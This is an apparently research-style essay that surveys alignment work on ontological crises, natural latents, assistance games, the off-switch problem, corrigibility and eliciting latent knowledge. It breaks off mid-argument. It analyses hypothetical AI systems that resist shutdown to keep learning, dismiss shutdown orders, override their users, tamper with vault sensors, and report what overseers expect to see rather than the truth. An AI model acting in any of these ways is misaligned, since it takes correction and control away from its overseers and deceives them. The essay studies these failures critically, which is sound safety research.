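Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. To do this, it needs a translation, φ, that takes each state *s* of the nuclear model and gives the corresponding state of the atomic one. If U₀ is the old goal, the new goal is

U₁(s) = U₀(φ(s))

This gives a number for every state of the nuclear model, whether or not φ is the right translation.

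Suppose the agent considers three rules for which nuclei to label as type 6. It could label all nuclei with six protons, only those with six protons and six neutrons, or any nucleus bonded to four others of the same element. If a unit is a fixed number of atoms, the agent has the resources to make 1,000 units of ordinary diamond, 960 units of diamond purified to remove the heavier kinds of carbon, or 5,000 units of silicon crystal, which has the same pattern of bonds as diamond.

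| Plan | Score if carbon means six protons | Score if carbon means six protons and six neutrons | Score if the bond pattern decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diamond | 1,000 | 946 | 1,000 |
| Purified diamond | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| Silicon crystal | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The figure of 946 reflects the fact that about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. The stricter rule counts an atom only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, and the probability of that is 0.989⁵, or about 0.946.

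Each rule makes a different plan the best one. If the agent adopts the bond-pattern rule, it will make silicon. Its preferences will be complete and consistent. When it reviews the plan, it will recompute the three scores in the last column and find that 5,000 is the highest. Each time it reviews its progress, it will find that it has made more "diamond". It can't use the old goal as an independent check, because that goal applies to the nuclear model only through the translation.

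In Soares's version, the programmers train the agent on outcomes labelled with the correct amount of diamond. If their examples were diamond, graphite and water, the bond-pattern rule would reproduce every label. One block of silicon labelled 0 would show that the rule is wrong. Soares suggests that an agent could keep its labelled examples and reinterpret them whenever its model improves. He finds this promising but thinks formalising it will require new ideas.

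Carbon-13 is harder to settle, because programmers who had never heard of neutrons may have no intention about it. Arbital makes the same point with carbon-14 and compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can use the word "person" without difficulty. If she later redefines it in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, her definition will either include or exclude chimpanzees, even if she never considered how much she should care about them. Translating a goal into new concepts can therefore settle a moral question without anyone noticing.

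The agent could ask the programmers about unclear cases. Arbital warns that it would first have to find them, and if its definition of "programmer" mentions carbon atoms, that definition may have broken too. A commenter on the article was unconvinced, because whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could presumably teach it again under the new physics. The commenter thought the difficulty came from the toy example, which leads people to write a world-model by hand and point to diamond inside it. Hardly anyone expects to build a real system that way. The objection seems right about the atomic agent's failure. But an agent that learns its concepts from examples still has to extend them to cases the examples didn't cover, and it can make errors like the silicon mistake when it does.

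### De Blanc's method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to compute a translation instead of leaving it to common sense. He didn't want to avoid the problem by defining goals over the agent's inputs, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders care about.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

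The translation φ assigns to each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. A second map, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse. To test the pair, start from a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc chooses the maps that make the total error as small as possible:

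Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is 0 when they match. (The observation terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, since the ones in his printed formula multiply matrices whose sizes don't fit.)

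De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, but then it learns that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck in several different places, and he reports the best result of ten runs. To carry the goal over, the agent averages the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in φ. The last column below applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third square of the old corridor.

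| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent should go to the new right end, as most people would expect. The result for the other goal is less clear, because the third square in the old corridor was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor those are different squares, the third and the fourth, and the map gives full utility to the fourth. If the programmer had put a charging point two steps from the left end, the agent would stand in the wrong place and still pass a check against the translated goal.

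De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is roughly true for the four-square model, where each square returns to itself at least 85% of the time. But some loss is unavoidable when five squares are translated into four and back, and the middle square of the five-square model returns to itself only 28% of the time. It more often ends up as one of its neighbours.

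The larger limitation is that the agent holds both models, so the error measures how well its old beliefs fit its new ones. A low error doesn't show what the programmer had in mind when she assigned utilities to the old states, and even an error of 0 can leave the goal completely undetermined. Suppose both models of the plaque that a company promised to launch into space have two hidden states, "aboard" and "missing". Neither state ever changes, and nothing the agent does or sees depends on which is real. A map that matches "aboard" with "aboard" has an error of 0, but so does a map that swaps the two states, because de Blanc deliberately ignores their names and uses only the structure. An agent with the swapped map would prefer the plaque to be missing.

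De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and hopes it will be a starting point for further work. The method takes too much computation for large models. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents that get new sensors or motors. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent that serves human values might need to reinterpret them the same way.

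### Natural latents

De Blanc looks for the best translation between two particular models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be sure that a translation exists without knowing what the other model looks like. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of gas in a sealed container.

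A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. Formally, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty H(Λ | X₁) is at most some small ε, and so is H(Λ | X₂). H is entropy in bits, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit.

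Temperature approximately meets both. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in either region, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules' motions in one region from those in the other.

Suppose that Bob's latent variables also meet the mediation condition, so they account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variables he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is information they share, and Bob's variables contain all the information they share. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it. He could equally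 have used X₂, so each of them alone must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

Their numerical example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, since the flips are independent once you know it. The majority side is approximately redundant, since the two batches usually agree on it. If the bias is 0.7, for example, both will almost certainly come up mostly heads. The second batch is a poor guide to the first only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. Averaged over all possible biases, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about one batch's majority after seeing the other.

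The theorem limits the uncertainty about the majority, given the bias, to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Suppose Alice cares whether a coin comes up mostly heads, and Bob's model contains only a number for the coin's bias. Her concept has a close counterpart in his model, which is a bias above one half. Bob's number can't be recovered from her concept, because "mostly heads" could mean a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. Her concept also isn't natural in the full sense, because it doesn't mediate between batches of flips. If it did, then once you knew the coin came up mostly heads, seeing one batch wouldn't help predict the next, but a batch with 900 heads helps a great deal. For her concept to carry over into Bob's model, it only needs to be redundant, meaning that it can be worked out from any one batch, as long as his variables mediate.

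Two pieces cut from the same diamond crystal agree in density, hardness and the way they scatter X-rays, and either piece alone is enough to identify the material. By the theorem, a nuclear model that explains why the pieces are alike should contain something that distinguishes diamond from silicon. The nuclear and atomic models make different predictions about some experiments, but the theorem requires them to agree only about the two pieces. It doesn't settle whether carbon-13 counts. Both pieces contain about 1.1% of it, so the new model can represent that proportion too, whether or not the programmers care about it.

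Many things that people value are probably less redundant than diamond. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's patients are depressed, and that 80% of those patients sleep badly, compared with 30% of the others. A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether he is depressed. After she learns how he sleeps, she still has 0.60 bits on average. If his energy levels are equally informative, and depression explains the whole connection between the two, the theorem limits the uncertainty in another model to 1.2 bits. That is more than the doctor started with, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Larger bodies of evidence would help, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls of a biased die into two sets of 500. Similarly, two separate years of a patient's medical records might each show clearly whether he was depressed. But if depression is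 a network of problems that cause one another, knowing that a patient has at least three of them won't explain every connection between them, and the mediation condition will fail.

Some distributions have no natural latent, and a believer's concept of ghosts may have no counterpart in a better model. Even when a natural latent exists, Alice and Bob still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables. A system can check mediation and redundancy within its own model, but these checks don't show whether the variable it found is the one the person meant. There may also be very many candidates. Robert Adragna points out that a collection of dogs has a natural latent for "dog" and that smaller groups within it, such as grey dogs with three legs, share further properties. He asks which of these a capable AI system would learn.

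### Do learned concepts match human ones?

Callum McDougall, in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), separates three claims that people often make together: that the physical world can be summarised with far less information than it contains, that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at the same summaries. Whether a system's concepts match what a person intends depends mostly on the second claim, but much of the recent evidence is about whether AI models agree with one another.

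Wentworth and Lorell offer some informal evidence that people and machines have similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept when they hear it, and researchers have found apparent counterparts of human concepts inside neural networks. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, similarly describes networks whose representations of numbers, weekdays and months reflect how these things are arranged in the world. The 2025 paper on natural latents doesn't test its conditions on a trained network's concepts. Its only quantitative example is the coin, and it presents the gas and the die as intuitive cases.

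The best-known claim about agreement between models is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. As support, *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites work in which researchers translated between the embeddings of different models (the lists of numbers that represent their inputs) without training on paired examples.

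More recent work casts doubt on the hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how researchers measure agreement. Much of the evidence comes from checking whether two models place the same items close together, but two models could both place oranges near lemons and still arrange everything else differently. The paper leaves open whether models also converge on the same overall arrangement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their representations agreed mainly in the early stages, where a model processes its input, and agreed most on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random settings were more alike than trained ones, so a substantial part of the similarity seems to come from the networks' shared design rather than from what they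 learned about the world. Even if models do converge, that would only show coherence, because models with similar training could share a concept that differs from the human one.

Direct comparisons with people are harder to interpret. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam designed for people can show that someone understands a concept only because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. A student who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly probably isn't making the usual mistakes. A language model might answer the same questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept in a way that no student would, and the exam wouldn't detect it. The labels on diamond, graphite and water failed for much the same reason. A human chemist would be unlikely to confuse diamond with anything that shared its pattern of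 bonds.

*Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested language models on the board game Concept, in which players guess a word from a series of hints. People succeed more than 90% of the time, while none of the models tested exceeded 40%. This gap may be weak evidence about the models' concepts, because the models had trouble working out what the other player was trying to convey and revising a first guess when new hints arrived. A model could fail at both and still have an ordinary concept of the word.

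All of this leaves out most of the concepts that matter for human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticises Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs and trees and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes examples for testing the mathematics, from balls, oranges and an enclosed gas to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet work through them.

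One reader suggested adding honesty and asked whether it is dishonest to deceive ants with poisoned bait. Another asked the same about an ambush in war. A third replied that calling something dishonest partly means calling it bad. If so, two people could agree on every fact about an ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest. A system that had learned the concept perfectly from one of them would then misrepresent what the other meant.

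## An assistant that infers what its user wants

The diamond maximiser's programmers gave it a fixed goal, which failed when the machine's model of physics changed. Designers could instead build a system that starts out unsure what its user wants and learns from what she does. The usual model is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine work for the same reward but only the person knows what it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind the approach: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The best-known formal version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goal from her behaviour.

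The assistant has a reason to seek outside signals because it allows that its representation of what its user wants could be wrong. But it uses that same representation to decide when her answer is worth waiting for.

### Why an uncertain robot defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot considering an action worth U to a person. Only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

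If she judges correctly, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Therefore

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

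Suppose a travel assistant is about to buy a non-refundable ticket. It estimates a 60% chance that the ticket is worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Buying the ticket without asking her has an expected value of 2, and asking first has an expected value of 6. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is still worth 5, and it is better than buying without asking as long as she errs less than 40% of the time.

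Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in her choice, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. The second term is the loss her interference would cause if she pressed the switch at random.

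### A robot that is certain and wrong

Now suppose the assistant is certain that the ticket is worth +2, because it is cheap, and still expects her to make a mistake 10% of the time. Asking her is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, less than the 2 it expects from buying the ticket outright, so it buys the ticket without asking. But the flight lands at 3 a.m. and she will be travelling with a baby, so the ticket is worth −10 to her.

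| Choice | Expected value if unsure | Expected value if certain of +2 | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| Ask first | 5 | 1.8 | −1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant considered whether to consult her. That decision was a self-check because it relied on the assistant's own mistaken belief about the ticket's value. The assistant would have asked her if it had assigned even a 2.2% probability to the true value, −10.

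The assistant's estimate of her reliability also depends on the mistaken value. In the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. Someone who turns down a +2 ticket 10% of the time would accept a −10 ticket only about once in 59,000 times. The assistant therefore overrode a person who was almost certain to decide correctly.

A system can be right to refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch. The car and the travel assistant do the same calculation. The car is right because its belief about what to do is true, but the calculation can't establish that.

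Designers can't solve the problem by making every system extremely uncertain either. In the simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The best level of uncertainty is the one the evidence supports, but working that out requires a sound model of the user.

### A sign error in the reward

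Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the goal gives a system a reason to be corrigible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests this argument by giving the robot the sort of bug a programmer might introduce.

The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely until it hears her orders. In 10% of cases, the robot has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty robot values it at 54. It prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing she tells it about θ can change its choice.

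The sign error and θ = 1 coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can't make up for this, since the most anyone can gain in them is 2. Adding the option to shut down doesn't help either, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. The theorems about deference assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given its evidence, which is not true in this case.

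Carey then considers hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one. The person gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the order takes effect, a faulty robot will avoid it. Offering the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expected to lose works if avoiding that place has a slight disadvantage for the robot, but fails if avoiding it has a slight advantage.

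*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Neither would be easy to guarantee for a real user.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system is wrong. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference strictly above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. The system then no longer has to work out whether deferring is worthwhile, but someone still has to define deference correctly. The toddler example shows that obeying every request may also be too much to ask. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires only that a system not try to prevent shutdown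 requests in specified circumstances. If the system has to judge whether those circumstances hold, it could be wrong in the same way as the travel assistant.

### Deferring only until it has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then choose for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

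Arbital's example is an AI with three candidate goals, each equally likely to be the right one. It starts pursuing the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong. Suppose its best compromise between the other two would score 40 out of 100 under either, while people left to themselves would score 60 under whichever is right. Given only those two options, the AI prefers to be shut down. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then score 95. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything more.

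If the right goal is among the three candidates, the AI could be correct that people will be better off, and defenders of assistance games reasonably ask what is wrong with that. Arbital grants that if an AI's learning reliably ended at people's real values, its designers could let it improve itself as fast as it could. The danger comes when those values, V, are not among the candidates. However much evidence the AI sees, it will then settle on some other target, T, and defend it as firmly as if its programmers had written T in from the start.

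Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It doesn't know which colour that is, so it has good reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

Making the AI permanently uncertain about the right goal doesn't help. It will defer to people only if it believes they act on the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believes their behavior is unrelated to the right goal, it has no reason to defer and will pursue an average of the candidate goals.

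### Orders that look like mistakes

A system whose candidates are all wrong might still detect that people keep behaving in ways it didn't predict. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who orders one of ten actions in each round and sometimes picks badly. A robot tries to learn her preferences from the orders, then does what it predicts she would want. If its model of her is right, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys, because it stops carrying out her mistakes.

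The researchers then changed which features of the actions the robot knew about. A robot that did not know about some of the features its user cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, and still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

Suppose a travel assistant considers only price and travel time, and treats less of each as better. Its user orders a flight that is slower and more expensive than another because it lands at noon. No weighting of price and time makes that flight the best choice, so her order looks like a mistake. An assistant that also considered airlines might wrongly infer that she likes this airline, and would still book the flight she wanted.

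Milli and colleagues turned this pattern into a test. Their robot obeys the user's first ten orders regardless of its estimate of what she wants, and checks whether it could explain each order taken alone. A robot that fits its estimate closely to her orders should nearly always be able to explain a single one. If it often can't, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

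Carey found a case that the test misses. Suppose the robot represents two different actions as one and always performs the worse of the two. Each time the person orders the better action, the robot records only the label they share, so it predicts her orders with perfect accuracy and passes the test. It would keep performing the worse action indefinitely, even if she was ordering it to shut down.

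### A robot that can't explain a correction

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried a similar idea with real people and a robot arm. Their robot assumes that a person is more likely to choose a movement x if it has a low cost under her goal θ:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of x under θ)

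The number β measures how closely her behaviour follows the goal. At 0 she moves at random, and at very high values she moves almost perfectly. Most methods fix β in advance, so when no hypothesis fits well, the robot still learns from the one that fits least badly. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β along with θ. If β is low for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains her behaviour well.

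Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three concerns: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

| What participants tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | the right goal, with high confidence in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
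| Keep the arm away from their own bodies | no | low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from a different starting position | no | for some demonstrations, high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | no clear answer from one demonstration, the right goal from all 12 |

In the second case, the robot detected that its list of goals was inadequate. In the third, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. The fourth was closer to a false alarm. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so the formula rated their movements as poor even though the robot accounted for the table.

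The researchers also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. To estimate β, the robot compares how hard the person pushed with the smallest push that would have produced the changes it can measure. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. Someone trying to turn the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but their push is an inefficient way to lower a cup. With 12 new participants, β was significantly higher for corrections the robot could represent than for those it could not.

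In the final experiment, another 12 people corrected the arm as it learned. The experimenters showed them the desired path beforehand, which gave the study an outside standard. When the robot couldn't represent the correction, the new method left it closer to the desired result than a method that trusted every push (p = 0.001). The two methods didn't differ significantly when the robot could represent the correction. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done. This makes sense, because a robot with no concept of the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, and the new method only stops it from treating the push as a request about the table.

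### Which errors leave a trace

The robot arm's check can catch representation errors because it uses an outside signal, the person's own movement. It can detect an error without identifying her real goal, as long as her movement is improbable under every goal the arm can represent.

Carey's sign error would leave this kind of trace. The faulty robot expects a sensible person to order the risky action whatever θ is, so its model gives an order for the safe action a probability below 1%. Carey's robot treats such an order as the person's mistake because it never considers that its reward function might be wrong. A robot that also estimated β would have evidence that something was wrong, especially if a shutdown order followed.

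A system can't tell from a person's behaviour that its hypothesis is wrong if that hypothesis predicts the behaviour as well as the right one would. This happened with the laptop, with the two actions that shared a label, and with the ranked worlds, where disliking news of mass killings explained every choice. The confident travel assistant had a simpler problem, which was that it bought the ticket before its user could do anything it hadn't predicted.

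More varied evidence can help. Suppose avoiding the person's body also means avoiding the laptop in 80% of situations. Ten demonstrations in independently chosen situations would all fit the wrong goal only about 11% of the time, whereas ten from one unlucky starting position might fit it every time.

Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method to be that a system with a rich set of hypotheses may always find one that fits. This conflicts somewhat with the advice from Milli and colleagues to err on the side of extra features. Extra features make a robot more likely to obey, but they also make it easier for the robot to fit a hypothesis to an order that should have lowered its confidence. Bobu and colleagues' method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a poor model of how people move, so a low β doesn't show which one to fix.

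It is also unclear what a robot should do once it finds that it can't explain someone's behavior. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask when the robot and the person are working together, but say that a robot helping with a set task might dismiss the person's correction and carry on. Milli and colleagues would have the robot obey. Dismissing an odd push on a robot arm is probably harmless, but Carey's faulty robot dismisses a shutdown order because the order makes no sense to it.

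### Whether reflection repairs the goal

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful that a system could correct its own errors. He proposes an agent that acts on a person's short-term preferences, which normally include being able to correct the agent. If she finds it less corrigible than she would like, it has misunderstood one of her preferences and has a reason to fix the mistake. Christiano concludes that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more so. He describes a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designers only have to get the agent close enough to the target for it to move towards it.

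Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* describes errors that an AI won't correct on its own. An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct this as it learns more about the world. An AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing won't correct that, because changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. For much the same reason, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. A property is a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if it could take several forms and an AI with any one of those forms would choose to keep the form it has. Arbital's other examples include an AI's starting probabilities and the theory it uses to make decisions.

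These claims are compatible if they concern different agents. The paperclip maximiser doesn't want anyone to correct it, while Christiano's agent does. A commenter on the Arbital article makes this point, arguing that a system that defers to the judgements people would reach on reflection could replace its own starting probabilities with the ones they would endorse.

Another commenter replies that this may only move the problem into the system's model of people. Suppose a system learns that adding up everyone's welfare, weighted by probability, predicts human choices well in training. If a stranger later promises it an unimaginably large benefit, the system might hand over everything it has, even though the promise is almost certainly a lie, because a tiny chance of so large a benefit outweighs the loss in its calculation. The first commenter doubts that such cases would come up for the agents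 he has in mind, and says there are no compelling examples of plausible failures.

Christiano's argument seems strongest for errors about ordinary preferences. If the travel assistant wrongly believes that its user likes window seats, and it wants her to correct it, one complaint is enough. The argument is weaker when the error concerns what counts as a correction. Suppose the assistant recognises a complaint only if she types it into a feedback form, but she starts booking her own flights instead of using the form. The assistant finds no complaints and concludes that she is satisfied. Trying harder to be corrigible would only make it check the form more often, unless it already had some reason to treat her absence as a complaint. Christiano's condition that the agent be "sufficiently" corrigible doesn't specify how well it must understand what counts as a correction at the start.

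## The guarded vault: a reporter that passes every consistency test

People can also ask a system what it has worked out about things they can't see. A system that plans to suppress news of a massacre must have predicted the massacre, so someone could ask it. But it might only answer with what the person would have believed anyway. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

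The example is a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and so many locks, sensors and other devices that no person could operate them all, so an AI system does. Part of the system is a *predictor*, a neural network that predicts future camera footage from current footage and a proposed series of actions. The system considers many plans, scores each by how good its predicted footage would look to a person, and carries out the one with the highest score.

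Some of the best-looking plans may swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for the picture to predict that footage correctly, so its internal calculations contain that information. To extract it, the designers add a *reporter*, a second output that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

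The designers train the reporter on cases where people can be sure what happened. For example, they could let a weak AI operate the vault, so any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Suppose the predictor and the person each have a model of the vault made up of linked variables. The person's model has one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have a variable for every point in space that gives what is there. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce:

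- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *o* the actions and footage, and *h* the variables in the person's model. The direct translator answers from f(z), where f is the translation. The human simulator answers from P_H(h | o), the probabilities the person would assign to *h* after seeing *o*.

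The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond there?"

| What happened | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, camera working | empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| Diamond gone, photo taped crookedly over the lens | photo with visible edges | no | no | yes |
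| Diamond gone, perfect fake footage | diamond | no | yes | no |
| Diamond there, perfect fake footage | empty pedestal | yes | no | no |

The reporters differ only in the last two rows, where a person would give the wrong label. Adding such cases to the training data would make things worse, because it would favor the human simulator. Suppose the designers collect 10,000 labels, 20 of them wrong because perfect fakes fooled the labelers. The human simulator reproduces those mistakes, so it matches every label. The direct translator answers correctly and is marked wrong on those 20.

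To get correct labels for deceptive cases, a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool her colleagues and then record what she did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. She exploits flaw 9, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. Her label is an outside signal that counts against a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws would match her label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

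AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to gain predictive power than improving human understanding. People could also adopt the predictor's model, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, a problem called ontology mismatch.

### Why a simulated human is consistent

People could question a reporter about one night in the vault and look for contradictions. The human simulator's answers agree with one another because they all come from a single set of probabilities. They fit the footage because those probabilities take it into account, and they match people's expectations about how vaults and thieves behave because the probabilities come from a model of human reasoning.

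Suppose a thief plays old footage through the camera system and takes the diamond. The human simulator reports that nobody came in, that the footage is live, and that the pedestal looks the same as yesterday because nobody has touched the diamond. All three answers are false, but each supports the others.

No amount of questioning about the night of the theft would expose the simulator, because its answers depend only on *o*. It would give the same answers about a night with no theft if the vault took the same actions and the camera showed the same footage. A reviewer who has only the answers and the footage can't tell the two nights apart, just as the backup agent couldn't tell the two administrators apart. The reviewer may even mark down the direct translator, because "the diamond is gone" seems to contradict footage of a diamond.

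Comparing many nights is a better test, as Christiano and colleagues show with an example. For a certain range of plans, people believe that the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with its sensors so that nothing seems wrong. They don't know that plans which repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory raise the chance of tampering to 49%, though the predictor's model includes this. Under those plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The reporters explain this differently:

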